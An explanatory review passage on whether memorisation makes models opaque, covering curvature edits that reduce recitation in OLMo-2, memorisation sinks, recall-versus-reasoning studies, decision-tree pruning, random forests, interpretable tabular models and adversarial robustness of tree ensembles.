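The approximate curvature of each component is λᵢμⱼ. The edit ranks the components by curvature, keeps the highest until they account for a chosen share of the total, and sets the rest to zero. For example, if the λs are 10 and 1 and the μs are 8 and 2, the four components have curvatures of 80, 20, 8 and 2, which add up to 110. If the chosen share is 60%, the kept components must add up to at least 66, so the edit keeps the first and sets the other three to zero.

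The ranking can be made without knowing which passages the model has memorised, but Merullo and colleagues used known memorised passages to choose which layers to edit.

### Less recitation, slightly worse prediction

They first checked whether the language model OLMo-2 7B uses different components for memorised text than for other text. At the input to MLP layer 22, the half of the directions with the lowest curvature responded 23.1% more strongly to memorised text than to other text. The tenth with the highest curvature responded 26% more strongly to the other text. Both groups responded to both kinds of text, so the differences are of degree.

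Merullo and colleagues then edited layers 23 to 25, keeping 60% of the curvature. The table compares the result with two alternatives. BalancedSubnet uses examples of memorised text to learn which individual weights to delete. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits each matrix into parts and keeps the largest ones, without measuring curvature.

| OLMo-2 7B | Original | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet | SVD |
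|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised training passages recited exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| Memorised historical quotations recited exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% | 60.0% | 17.5% |
| Perplexity on other text (lower is better) | 19.04 | 22.84 | 23.59 | 22.49 |

The rise in perplexity from 19.04 to 22.84 means that the edited model needs about 0.26 more bits per token. BalancedSubnet did badly on the quotations, which were not among the examples it learned from. Neither the curvature edit nor SVD relied on such examples, and they did about equally well on this model. Curvature had a clearer advantage in a model with 1 billion parameters, where 27.7% of the quotations survived the edit, compared with 39.6% for SVD.

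The edited model still retained some of the missing text. When Merullo and colleagues shifted the prompts, the average length of text it reproduced exactly doubled, from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. This was still better than the older methods that Huang and colleagues tested in 2024, where the reproduced passages grew from around 20 tokens to about 35. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to remove memorised content completely, and they expect that further training could bring some back.

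Their experiment with images gives a clearer result, because the researchers knew exactly which labels the model had to memorise. They trained vision transformers on ImageNet with 10% of the labels replaced at random. The edit reduced the share of mislabelled images given their memorised label from 81.6% to 3.5%, and raised the share given their true label from 10.5% to 66.5%. It also raised accuracy on new images from 67.0% to 71.7%, although a model trained without random labels reached 77.2%.

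Before the edit, the network must have contained much of what it needed to classify those images correctly. Liu and Lu found the same in clock arithmetic, but unlike the curvature edit, their best filter depended on knowing the solution in advance. Memorised labels can therefore hide general patterns in a fairly large network as well as in a toy one.

### Abilities that depend on the same directions

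If low-curvature directions held only memorised text, deleting them would leave every other ability intact. Merullo and colleagues compared OLMo-2 7B's scores on a range of tasks before and after the edit.

| Task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Open-book questions, with a source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Closed-book questions, answered from the model's own knowledge | 74–86% |
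| Mathematics that relies on arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The damage to arithmetic was surprisingly specific. In a word problem about sheep in three cities, the edited model followed the same steps as the original and correctly found 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but added them up to 220 instead of 260. Accuracy also fell more on rarer kinds of fact. It dropped by 78% for the chief executives of companies but barely changed for the largest cities of countries.

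The weights here do not split cleanly into memorised and general ones. The tasks were affected to varying degrees, and performance on arithmetic, which has exact general rules, fell more than fact recall did.

One explanation is that the model has memorised many sums. Another is that precise calculation depends on directions that few other inputs use, so their average curvature is low even though they belong to a general method. Merullo and colleagues don't decide between these explanations, and they cite work finding that language models add numbers using trigonometry. If the edit deletes an algorithm like that, it removes something researchers could in principle decode, as Nanda and colleagues decoded a model's method for clock arithmetic. Low curvature shows that few inputs depend on a direction, but it doesn't rule out that the direction has a general meaning.

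### Whether memories have a location

Editing would be simpler if each memory sat in a few identifiable neurons. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) found in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* that the networks they studied often used only about five neurons or channels, spread over various layers, to memorise an atypical training example. They also developed a training method that steers memorisation into neurons chosen in advance. Switching those neurons off cut accuracy on memorised examples from 100% to 3%.

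According to *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025), Chang and colleagues showed in 2024 that researchers could find neurons in language models that contribute to a memorised sequence, but that removing them often affected other memorised sequences too. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) describes several studies that traced memorised labels in image classifiers to the deeper layers, but conflicting studies of whether language models store facts in their higher or lower layers.

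The disagreement may come partly from what the models were trained to memorise. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, trained small language models on 20,000 simple stories that appeared once and 100 that appeared 128 times. In a second version, they attached random strings of tokens to the repeated stories. They then used two existing methods to find the neurons responsible for the memorised text, and switched those neurons off.

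One method was highly effective at removing the random strings but much less effective on the natural stories. With both methods, removing natural stories harmed the model's predictions on new text more than removing random strings did. Ghosal and colleagues argue that a model memorises a natural story partly by adjusting features it already uses for language in general. A random string has little in common with ordinary text, so it can occupy more separate neurons. They also proved, for a simplified network and under certain assumptions, that gradient descent doesn't reach the solution that keeps memorisation separate from general features.

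If memorised natural text shares its neurons with general language ability, many parameters serve both purposes at once, which is a problem for the strongest form of the claim about opacity. Memorisation could still contribute to opacity, though, because a feature that also stores parts of several stories may be harder to recognise.

### Giving memorised text its own neurons

If ordinary training mixes memorised content with general ability, a different kind of training might separate them. Ghosal and colleagues first tried letting repeated text change only a reserved group of neurons and all other text change only the rest. The resulting model was worse at predicting new text, because most of its neurons learned nothing from the repeated text. Switching off the reserved neurons made it worse still, because the other neurons had come to depend on them.

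The paper's second method, the one it is named after, trains most of the network on all the text. Each repeated sequence also has its own set of extra neurons, called memorisation sinks, which are active only when the model trains on that sequence. The shared neurons keep partly forgetting a memorised sequence as they train on other text. The sinks are protected from this, so memorised content builds up in them, and researchers can later switch them off.

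Ghosal and colleagues tested this on models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on general text with some repeated stories. After standard training, the loss on repeated stories was about 200 times lower than on unseen ones. Switching off the sinks closed more than half of this gap, and the model still predicted new text as well as a standard model. A substantial part of the gap remained, so the separation was incomplete. The method also requires developers to identify repeated sequences during training, although it still worked with mistakes in up to 10% of cases.

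A model may still contain memorised content that it no longer reproduces. *Finding DoRI* (2025) describes an example in the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.4. After researchers pruned the neurons linked to memorised images, the original prompts no longer produced the images, but specially constructed inputs still did. A study of whether such pruning makes a model easier to interpret would have to check that the memorised content was gone.

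### Recall and reasoning

Memorised content would be less of an obstacle if it were confined to recall, because researchers could then study a model's reasoning separately. In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) looked for a division between recall and reasoning in Qwen2.5-7B. They identified layers, attention heads and neurons that were more active during recall tasks than reasoning tasks, or the reverse, then disabled them.

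| Disabled parts | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to recall | −15% | −2% |
| Linked to reasoning | −3% | −14% |
| Random parts of equal size | −2% | −2% |

The pattern is what one would expect if the two abilities used different parts of the model, but the evidence is weak. With only 30 questions of each kind, 15% is four or five questions. Fartale and colleagues also conclude that early layers handle recall and deeper layers handle reasoning, but two of the three layers that their cross-validation consistently linked to reasoning were layers 1 and 2.

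A larger study finds that models can store facts in places that their reasoning doesn't use. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) trained existing language models on new biomedical and academic facts, then asked questions that required combining two of them. For instance, a model might learn which gene is expressed in an embryo and which drug targets that gene, then have to say which drug targets the genes expressed in an embryo. Qwen-2.5-7B recalled 99.6% of the biomedical facts but answered only 12.4% of these two-step questions correctly.

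Dai and colleagues then copied the model's internal representation of the item in the question, such as a gene or drug, from one layer to another, without adding any information. Accuracy on the two-step questions rose to 50.4% with the best choice of layers, but this is an upper limit because finding those layers required knowing the right answers. In a more practical version, they trained a middle layer to match a deeper one, which nearly doubled Qwen2.5's accuracy on two-step questions without harming recall.

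These facts were new to the models, and facts learned in the original training may be better connected. Still, the results are consistent with those of the curvature edit, which barely affected reasoning when the prompt supplied the necessary facts. A researcher may be able to explain much of a model's reasoning while leaving its lookup of facts unexplained, as Google DeepMind ended up doing with the athletes.

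### The test nobody seems to have run

The most direct test of the claim would be to remove memorised content from a language model and measure whether the rest becomes easier to interpret. A limited search of arXiv papers from 2025 onwards found no study that does this, though one may exist elsewhere or under a different description.

*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) applied standard methods for removing knowledge to two-layer networks, using a framework that lets researchers inspect the knowledge in such a network's weights directly. The study examined whether the methods removed a concept or only stopped the network from expressing it, and how easily further training brought it back. Because the networks were readable from the start, the study couldn't show whether removing knowledge makes a network easier to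 interpret.

Suitable pairs of models already exist, such as OLMo-2 before and after the curvature edit, or a model with its memorisation sinks switched on and off. To control for size, researchers would also need to delete the same amount of other content.

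## Decision trees: how overfitting and readability relate

With a decision tree, anyone can check on paper whether removing memorised content makes the model easier to read, whereas doing this with a language model would be a large research project. Each step in the tree tests one named input, such as "is the patient older than 60?", so a person can let a tree fit noise, read it, cut off the branches that the noise caused, and read it again.

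### How a tree grows

The algorithm starts with all the training examples in one group. It tries every test of the form "is input *j* at most *t*?" and splits the group using the one that best separates the classes. Then it splits each of the two new groups in the same way, and so on. The groups it doesn't split further are the leaves, and each leaf predicts the most common class among its training examples.

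To compare tests, the algorithm needs a measure of how mixed a group is. A common choice, according to scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, the guide to a popular software library, is the Gini impurity:

$$H(Q)=\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)$$

Here *p*ₖ is the share of the group *Q* that belongs to class *k*. The impurity is 0 when all the examples belong to one class, and 0.5 when two classes are equally common. A test that divides *n* examples into a left and a right group gets the weighted average of their impurities,

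$$G=\frac{n_{\text{left}}}{n}H(Q_{\text{left}})+\frac{n_{\text{right}}}{n}H(Q_{\text{right}})$$

and the algorithm picks the test with the lowest *G*. It does this one step at a time, without checking whether a different choice now would allow a better tree later. Finding the best possible tree is a much harder problem, so a smaller tree with the same outputs may exist.

If nothing stops the algorithm, it keeps dividing groups until every leaf contains a single class. This works for any labels, including random ones, as long as no two examples have the same inputs and different labels. In the worst case, every example gets its own leaf, and the tree is a lookup table written as tests. Ten examples with coin-toss labels therefore need at most nine tests.

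Practitioners can prevent this by limiting the tree's depth, since a binary tree of depth three has at most eight leaves. They can also require a minimum number of examples in each leaf, or grow the full tree and prune it afterwards.

### A tree with one wrong label

Suppose a bus company lets children aged five and under travel free. A decision tree has to learn this rule from the records of ten children, aged 1 to 10, but the two-year-old's record is wrongly marked "pays".

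The whole group has four "free" labels and six "pays" labels, so its impurity is 0.48. The best first test is "aged 5 or under". The five older children all pay, so their group has an impurity of 0. The younger group has four "free" labels and one "pays", for an impurity of 0.32, so the test scores 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16. The next best test, "aged 6 or under", scores 0.27.

With correct labels, the tree would need only this one test. Because of the wrong label, the algorithm adds two more tests, "aged 2 or under" and then "aged 1 or under", to separate the two-year-old from everyone else.

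| Leaf | Training examples | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Over 5 | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | Pays |
| Over 2, up to 5 | 3, 4, 5 | Free |
| Over 1, up to 2 | 2 | Pays |
| Up to 1 | 1 | Free |

The tree gets all ten records right, but it predicts a fare for every two-year-old. It has also memorised a training example in Feldman's sense. A tree trained without the two-year-old's record would predict "free" at that age, so the record has the maximum memorisation score of 1. Yet the tree is readable. Anyone can see that it has a special branch for two-year-olds, that the branch is based on one example, and that children just above and below that age travel free.

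Cost-complexity pruning removes such branches by charging a price α for each leaf:

$$R_\alpha(T)=R(T)+\alpha\times(\text{number of leaves})$$

*R*(*T*) is the tree's error rate on the training data, and the best tree is the one with the lowest total. (By default, scikit-learn uses impurity instead of the error rate, which leads to the same pruned tree here.)

| Tree | Leaves | Training error | Total at α = 0.1 |
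|---|---|---|---|
| All three tests | 4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| "Aged 5 or under" and "aged 2 or under" | 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| "Aged 5 or under" only | 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| No tests, always "pays" | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Pruning with any α between 0.05 and 0.3 restores the company's rule. A smaller α leaves the mistake in the tree, and a larger α removes the rule along with the mistake.

However, the pruning formula doesn't take into account whether the record was wrong. If the company really did charge two-year-olds, the same ten records would produce the same pruned tree, which would then be missing a correct exception. This is Feldman's problem of the single example again. Practitioners usually choose α by checking predictions on data they held back, which helps only if those data include some two-year-olds.

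Pruning also helps on real data. In scikit-learn's *Post pruning decision trees with cost complexity pruning*, a fully grown tree classified tumours in a breast cancer dataset with 100% accuracy on the training data and 88% on test data. Raising the pruning parameter α made the tree smaller and shallower, and test accuracy was highest at α = 0.015.

Fitting noise makes trees harder to read by making them bigger. One wrong label doubled the number of leaves in the bus example, and thousands of wrong labels could add thousands of branches. But each branch would still consist of tests on named inputs, and someone with the training data could look up which examples it was added to fit.

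### Large trees without overfitting

A tree can also be enormous without fitting any noise. Suppose the right answer is "yes" whenever an odd number of 20 switches are on. Flipping any one switch changes the answer, so a tree has to test all 20 on every path, which takes 2²⁰ leaves, or about a million. An algorithm could learn this tree only from examples of every combination, but a programmer who knew the rule could generate it without any training data. The generated tree would have no generalisation gap and no memorised examples, but someone who read it branch by branch might never notice that it follows a one-sentence rule.

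A random forest, a more practical example, trains many trees and combines their predictions by vote. Each tree learns from its own random sample of the training examples, in which some examples appear several times and others not at all. For each test, the tree considers only a random selection of inputs. *Symbolic Branch Networks* (2025) notes that people can interpret the individual trees in a large ensemble, but that the ensemble's predictions come from the interaction of many different trees. To explain one prediction by a forest of 500 trees, a person would have to follow 500 paths and add up the votes.

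### Forests that fit noise and still generalise

In *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers*, Wyner, Olson and colleagues (2015) pointed out that random forests usually fit every training example, including the noisy ones. A fully grown tree exactly fits the random sample it was trained on. Each example appears in about 63% of these samples, so with enough trees the majority vote almost always matches its label.

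Wyner and colleagues argued that random forests do well because their trees fit even noisy training examples, rather than despite it. In a single tree, a noisy example typically causes wrong predictions in a thin strip of the input space. The strips run in different directions in different trees, so when the trees vote, the errors are confined to a small area around the noisy example. They called the resulting classifier "spiked-smooth".

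They tested this with two simulations on a square. In one, 80 of 400 training points had the wrong label, and the best rule was to give every new point the majority label. In the other, points inside a circle had one label and points outside it had the other, with 10% exceptions. AdaBoost, which appears in the table below, adds trees one at a time and gives more weight to the examples that earlier trees got wrong.

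| Method | Fits every training label | No pattern: share of the square that matches the best rule | Circle: error rate (best possible 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the nearest training point | Yes | 79% | 20% |
| AdaBoost | Yes | 87% | 13% |
| Random forest | Yes | 94% | 13% |
| Single pruned tree | No | 100% in principle | 18% |

The pruned tree did badly on the circle because it had too few horizontal and vertical cuts to trace a curve. In a larger simulation with 20 inputs, AdaBoost fitted 1,000 wrong labels in a training set of 5,000, but after 1,000 rounds it misclassified only 8 of 10,000 new points.

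Some researchers don't accept that interpolation explains the success of forests. *Randomization as Regularization* (2019) argues that forests don't necessarily fit every example, and that any method can produce a good model that also happens to fit its training data closely. In *Is interpolation benign for random forest regression?*, Arnould, Boyer and Scornet (2022) proved that several simple kinds of forest can't both fit every example and approach the best possible predictions as the data grow. Their experiments suggest that forests whose tests adapt to the data can do both if every tree trains on all the examples instead of a random sample.

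Whichever side is right, averaging hundreds of fully grown trees into a forest limits the damage from overfitting but makes the model much harder to read. A patient reader can follow a single fully grown tree, though such trees are known to predict badly, as Arnould and colleagues note. In this case, less overfitting comes with more opacity, the opposite of what even the weakest form of the claim would predict.

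A forest isn't completely opaque, though. *Why do Random Forests Work?* (2024) treats a forest's prediction as a weighted average over training examples, giving the most weight to those the trees group with the new input. A researcher could therefore list the examples behind a prediction, even if they couldn't summarise the 500 paths that selected them.

### Lookup tables, forests and networks as circuits

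Decision trees and neural networks look so different that it is hard to compare what they have memorised. Chatterjee and Mishchenko (2020), in *Circuit-Based Intrinsic Methods to Detect Overfitting*, made them comparable by converting both into circuits of logic gates, in which every signal is a 0 or a 1. They used the 60,000 handwritten digits of the MNIST training set, with either true or randomly shuffled labels.

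In a circuit for a lookup table, each training image has a signal that is 1 for that image and 0 for all others. Chatterjee and Mishchenko call a signal's value rare if it occurs for at most *l* training images. To test a model, they run each training image through the model's circuit, flip every rare value and measure how far training accuracy falls. In the lookup table, flipping values that occur for only one image reduces accuracy to the level of guessing.

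They tested three neural networks of the same design. When they flipped values that occurred for at most 64 images, accuracy fell by about 1.4% in a network with almost no generalisation gap, by 20% in one with a gap of 1.7 percentage points, and by 45% in one trained on shuffled labels. The test therefore correctly ranked the networks by overfitting without new data.

But even in the network trained on shuffled labels, about 90% of the training images produced no value unique to them, so the network didn't work like a lookup table. Chatterjee and Mishchenko concluded that even in random data, networks find patterns shared by several examples instead of storing examples one by one. This fits Google DeepMind's argument that pure memorisation leaves neurons with mixtures of examples, which are harder to read than a list.

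In trees, memorisation was easier to see. Chatterjee and Mishchenko trained two forests of ten trees, each of which saw every image.

| | True labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on new digits | 95.6% | About 10% |
| Nodes per tree (tests and leaves) | About 14,000 | About 70,000 |
| Average number of training images per leaf | About 9 | Fewer than 2 |

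The last row follows from the number of nodes, because about half the nodes in such a tree are leaves. Memorising the shuffled labels made the trees five times as large, whereas all three neural networks had 335,114 parameters whatever their labels. A tree's size, unlike a network's, is therefore a clue to how much it has memorised. Even the forest that learned the true labels had about 7,000 leaves per tree, far more than anyone could keep in mind.

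The circuit test failed when Chatterjee and Mishchenko compared forests with networks. The forest that had memorised shuffled labels lost accuracy more slowly than the network that generalised best. Most of the forest's leaves contained a single image, but its circuit had few rare values that affected the output. Chatterjee and Mishchenko suggested that someone could disguise a lookup table in the same way, by rebuilding it as a tree whose tests each divide the examples about evenly.

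Wiring the same network differently also changed the results. For example, a circuit with three inputs whose output always equals the first can pass that input straight through, or it can check separately for each of the four combinations in which the first input is 1. Both versions give the same answers, but the second contains a rare signal for each combination and looks like a lookup table. Even a researcher who knows every gate can therefore mistake a general rule for memorised examples, or fail to notice examples that a circuit has memorised.

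### Are readable models less accurate?

Leo Breiman, the statistician who introduced random forests, believed that accurate models generally had to be complicated. If that were true, some opacity would be unavoidable whether or not the models memorised anything. In 2001 he gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction, and called the conflict between simplicity and accuracy the "Occam dilemma".

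Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who designs readable models, argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) that Breiman was wrong about most tabular data (data in rows and columns, such as medical or credit records) with partly random outcomes. She says that he judged all trees by CART, his step-by-step algorithm from 1984, when computers were too slow to search for better trees. Newer algorithms can find small, accurate trees within seconds or minutes, even for large datasets.

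Rudin also reports that when her team predicted fires and explosions in New York's manholes, complex methods did no better than logistic regression, a simple weighted sum. The power company's engineers could understand that model, which let them point out problems in the data. She also cites Bruce Hoadley, who found at the credit-scoring company Fair Isaac that a readable scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights.

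Her explanation is the Rashomon effect, Breiman's name for the fact that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. If there are enough good models, some of them are likely to be simple. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, measure the effect with the Rashomon ratio:

$$\text{Rashomon ratio}=\frac{\text{number of models with error at most }\hat L_{\min}+\theta}{\text{number of models considered}}$$

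Here *L̂*ₘᵢₙ is the lowest training error among the models, and θ is a small allowance, such as one percentage point. If 50 of 10,000 possible trees have a training error within θ of the lowest, the ratio is 0.5%.

Semenova and colleagues argue that noisy labels lead to simpler models. The noise makes a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample, which widens the gap between its error on training data and on new data. An analyst who notices the gap switches to a simpler kind of model. A larger share of these simpler models perform almost as well as the best one, so an even simpler model may do just as well.

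They supported these steps with experiments. On four real datasets, adding label noise widened the gap for trees of fixed depth, and the trees that did best in cross-validation (repeated tests on held-back data) became shallower. On 19 datasets, the Rashomon ratio fell as the models became more complex. On 12 datasets, the number of good small trees tended to rise when up to 25% of the labels were flipped. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the link between noise and the Rashomon effect rests mostly on such experiments rather than on tight mathematical bounds.

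Noise therefore leads to more readable models in this account, but only because the analyst responds to overfitting by shrinking the model. An analyst using a model that can fit the noise without losing accuracy on new data, such as a forest or a large neural network, has less reason to look for a simpler one.

### Recent comparisons on tabular data

Recent results support a weaker version of Rudin's claim. *XNNTab* (2025) compares several models on seven datasets using macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that counts every class equally. The models include XGBoost, which builds an ensemble of trees where each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, and XNNTab itself, a neural network that uses a sparse autoencoder to make its features readable.

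| Model | Treated as interpretable | Average score over seven datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.58 |
| Single decision tree | Yes | 0.76 |
| Random forest | No | 0.78 |
| Ordinary neural network | No | 0.81 |
| XNNTab | Yes | 0.81 |
| XGBoost | No | 0.83 |

The single trees scored lower than XGBoost on every dataset, by 0.015 to 0.19, but higher than the random forest on two. Rudin's claim is about carefully optimised trees and other compact models, so an ordinary tree's score doesn't refute it. XNNTab, a neural network with more readable features, did as well as the ordinary network, which suggests that some of a neural network's opacity on these tasks is avoidable.

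The explainable boosting machine does match the best ensembles. It gives each input its own table of scores and adds up the scores. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), its average rank among six methods on 40 datasets was 2.75, almost the same as that of LightGBM, another tree ensemble, at 2.80. But it needed an average of 2,278 components on real datasets and 4,765 on synthetic ones. Two smaller models, with roughly 100 components each, trailed the leaders by an average of 0.6 to 1.4 points on a 100-point measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones.

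*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), another broad comparison, tested 16 models on 51 datasets. It included tree ensembles but no single decision trees. Tree ensembles still performed well, but the best neural networks equalled or beat them after tuning and averaging over several versions. Networks pretrained for tabular data did best on small datasets. Combining different kinds of model gave the best results overall, but it also makes a system harder to read.

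Readable models can also take longer to train. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compares 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and reports that those designed to keep the model small took significantly longer. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews earlier evidence on whether readable models are less accurate. In one study of 16 drug-research tasks, opaque ensembles were more accurate, but choosing a readable model sacrificed little accuracy. Another study, of public policy decisions, found no direct trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but also found that supposedly interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain.

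### Images, text and the meaning of "interpretable"

Rudin limits her argument to noisy problems. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so its label isn't random, and she accepts that very complex neural networks dominate in computer vision and language. Her theory predicts this, because without noise there may be far fewer good models, and perhaps no simple one.

Trees also lose much of their readability on images. A doctor can interpret a split like "Is the patient older than 60?", but knowing whether pixel 312 is darker than 140 gives a reader almost no idea whether a digit is a 3. A tree is readable only if someone first supplies meaningful inputs. For images and text, a large part of what a neural network does is work out such inputs, for example whether an image contains a wheel, and this is the part researchers have trouble reading. So the readability of small trees on medical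 records is weak evidence that a readable replacement for a language model exists.

Readability can also mean different things. Lipton's distinction between simulating a model and understanding its parts applies to the explainable boosting machine. Each of its tables is easy to understand, but nobody could keep thousands of components in mind. A 2016 article in the science magazine Nautilus describes a workshop panel where every speaker defined "interpretability" differently. They seemed to agree that it required simplicity, but disagreed about whether the simplest model was the one with the fewest inputs, the sharpest distinctions or the shortest program.

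Lipton also questioned whether researchers should always want interpretable models. He argued that a model can learn from more features than any person could consciously consider, and that insisting on interpretability could limit the model. He suggested that researchers with enormous datasets could instead "place faith in empirical success".

### A misleading rule that isn't overfitting

The machine-learning researcher Rich Caruana and his colleagues reported a case that shows the risk of relying on empirical success alone. According to Nautilus, a team at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would develop severe complications, so that low-risk patients could go home. They tried several methods, and neural networks were right most often. Another method produced readable rules, and following one of them would have meant sending home patients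 who also had asthma, even though asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

The rule was accurate for the hospital's records because the hospital's policy was to send pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they rarely developed severe complications. Doctors who followed the rule could have withdrawn the intensive care that was preventing those complications.

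This was not overfitting, because the pattern would also hold for new patients under the same policy. The rule would have passed a test on held-back records, and there would have been no reason for cost-complexity pruning to remove it. It wasn't memorisation either, since the rule summarised many patients and didn't depend on any one of them. The doctors found the problem only because they could read the rule and knew enough about asthma to doubt it.

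Caruana and colleagues were certain that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. It would have been much harder to find there, even if the networks had no generalisation gap and had memorised nothing.

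## Adversarial vulnerability in decision trees and neural networks

A pattern can hold for new data and still mislead, as the asthma rule did. Adversarial examples are a more extreme case. They are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a model get them wrong, such as a photograph of a truck with faint noise added so that a classifier labels it a car. People often can't see the change, and the same classifier may do very well on ordinary new photographs.

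Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, took adversarial inputs as a sign that a model generalises badly, perhaps because its training did too little to prevent overfitting. If they were right, models that overfit less should be harder to fool. Readable models might also be safer, since anyone can check their rules. Decision trees are a good test of both ideas.

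### A small step across a threshold

Suppose a spam filter is a decision tree that marks a message as spam if it contains more than 3 links or, failing that, if more than 30% of its letters are capitals. The filter marks a message with 4 links and 20% capitals as spam, but deleting one link gets the message through, even though any reader would still recognise it as spam.

This tree is vulnerable because its output jumps whenever an input crosses a threshold, however small the change. That is true even if the tree hasn't overfitted. It might have learned its thresholds from a million messages, and they might be the best ones for new messages too.

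Overfitting can make the problem worse by adding thresholds. In the bus company example, the correct rule changes its answer for a three-year-old only if someone adds three years to the child's recorded age. After the tree has fitted the wrong record for the two-year-old, subtracting one year also changes the answer.

### What readability does provide

Each leaf of a decision tree has a list of conditions that an input must meet to reach it. For a single tree, anyone can therefore calculate the smallest change that flips a prediction exactly, by measuring how far the input would have to move to reach each leaf that gives a different answer and picking the nearest.

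For example, a spam message with 6 links and 34% capitals can get through only by reaching the one leaf that predicts "not spam". The smallest change that would work is to remove 3 links and reduce the capitals by 4 percentage points. Finding the smallest change in a tree with 1,000 leaves takes at most 1,000 checks, one for each leaf.

Which change counts as the smallest depends on the measure, so a model can be robust by one measure and fragile by another. Kantchelian and colleagues used four: the number of inputs changed, the sum of the changes, the straight-line distance, and the largest change to any one input.

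The calculation is much harder for an ensemble, because the leaves reached in different trees must all be compatible with the same input. An ensemble of 1,000 trees with 16 leaves each has 16¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of leaves, although most are impossible because their leaves place contradictory conditions on the input. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that even deciding whether any input produces a given answer is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

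They therefore gave the problem to a general-purpose optimisation program. They represented each test as a yes-or-no variable and added rules that keep the tests consistent, allow one active leaf per tree and require the final answer to flip. Among the inputs that satisfy these rules, the program looks for the one closest to the original. This worked for ordinary ensembles, but the program was still running after a day on an ensemble they had trained to resist attacks.

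### Accurate ensembles that are easy to fool

Kantchelian and colleagues trained seven models to tell handwritten 2s from 6s in MNIST. They then took 100 images that all seven models classified correctly and looked for the smallest change to each image that would fool each model. A boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees and a neural network each misclassified 0.25% of the test images, and a random forest of 80 trees misclassified 0.20%. Despite their accuracy, the two tree ensembles were the easiest to fool by all four measures of the size of the change.

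The comparison with the neural network is less certain than the others. For the trees, the researchers found the smallest possible change, but for the network they used an approximate search that may have missed smaller ones. The network could therefore have been more fragile than it appeared.

Overfitting is unlikely to explain the ensembles' fragility, because they made so few mistakes on the test images. Their reported error rates may be slightly too low, since the researchers used the same images to choose each model's settings. Memorised labelling errors are also an unlikely explanation, since Kantchelian and colleagues chose MNIST partly because they considered it free of such errors.

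### Trees trained to resist attacks

Ordinary tree-growing algorithms ignore how close examples lie to a threshold. In *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) instead scored each possible test as if an attacker could move nearby examples across the threshold.

Suppose the algorithm has to separate five spam messages from five legitimate ones. One threshold separates them perfectly, but two messages of each kind lie close enough for an attacker to push across it. A safer threshold puts one message of each kind on the wrong side, but no message lies close to it.

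| | Perfect threshold | Safer threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Gini impurity without an attacker | 0 | 0.32 |
| Gini impurity if an attacker moves the nearby messages | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Accuracy without an attacker | 100% | 80% |
| Accuracy under attack | 60% | 80% |

An ordinary tree would use the perfect threshold, while a robust tree would use the safer one. Finding the worst possible attack for every threshold would take too long, so Chen and colleagues used approximations. For boosted ensembles, they considered only four ways an attacker might move the examples.

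They then measured the average size of the smallest harmful change for ordinary and robust models. In the table, each input runs from 0 to 1, and the size of a change is the largest change to any one input.

| Model and data | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, robust | Smallest harmful change, ordinary | Smallest harmful change, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree, breast cancer | 94.2% | 94.8% | 0.173 | 0.463 |
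| Single tree, diabetes | 74.7% | 68.8% | 0.060 | 0.203 |
| Single tree, ionosphere | 92.9% | 98.6% | 0.096 | 0.358 |
| Boosted ensemble, handwritten 2s and 6s | 99.8% | 99.7% | 0.064 | 0.315 |
| Boosted ensemble, cod-rna | 96.5% | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.054 |

Accuracy fell by at most 8.5 percentage points, and two of the single trees became more accurate, possibly because avoiding thresholds where many examples lie close together also protects a tree from random noise. If so, the same change reduced both overfitting and adversarial vulnerability. But the test sets were small, and the improvement on the ionosphere data amounts to only four of 70 examples.

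Robustness can also make trees harder to read. Chen and colleagues needed deeper trees on some datasets to keep their ensembles accurate. Kantchelian and colleagues increased the maximum depth from four to six when they trained an ensemble on altered images, so each tree could have up to 64 leaves instead of 16. That ensemble was the most robust of their models when an attacker could change only a few pixels, but by the other three measures it was easier to fool than the ordinary ensemble.

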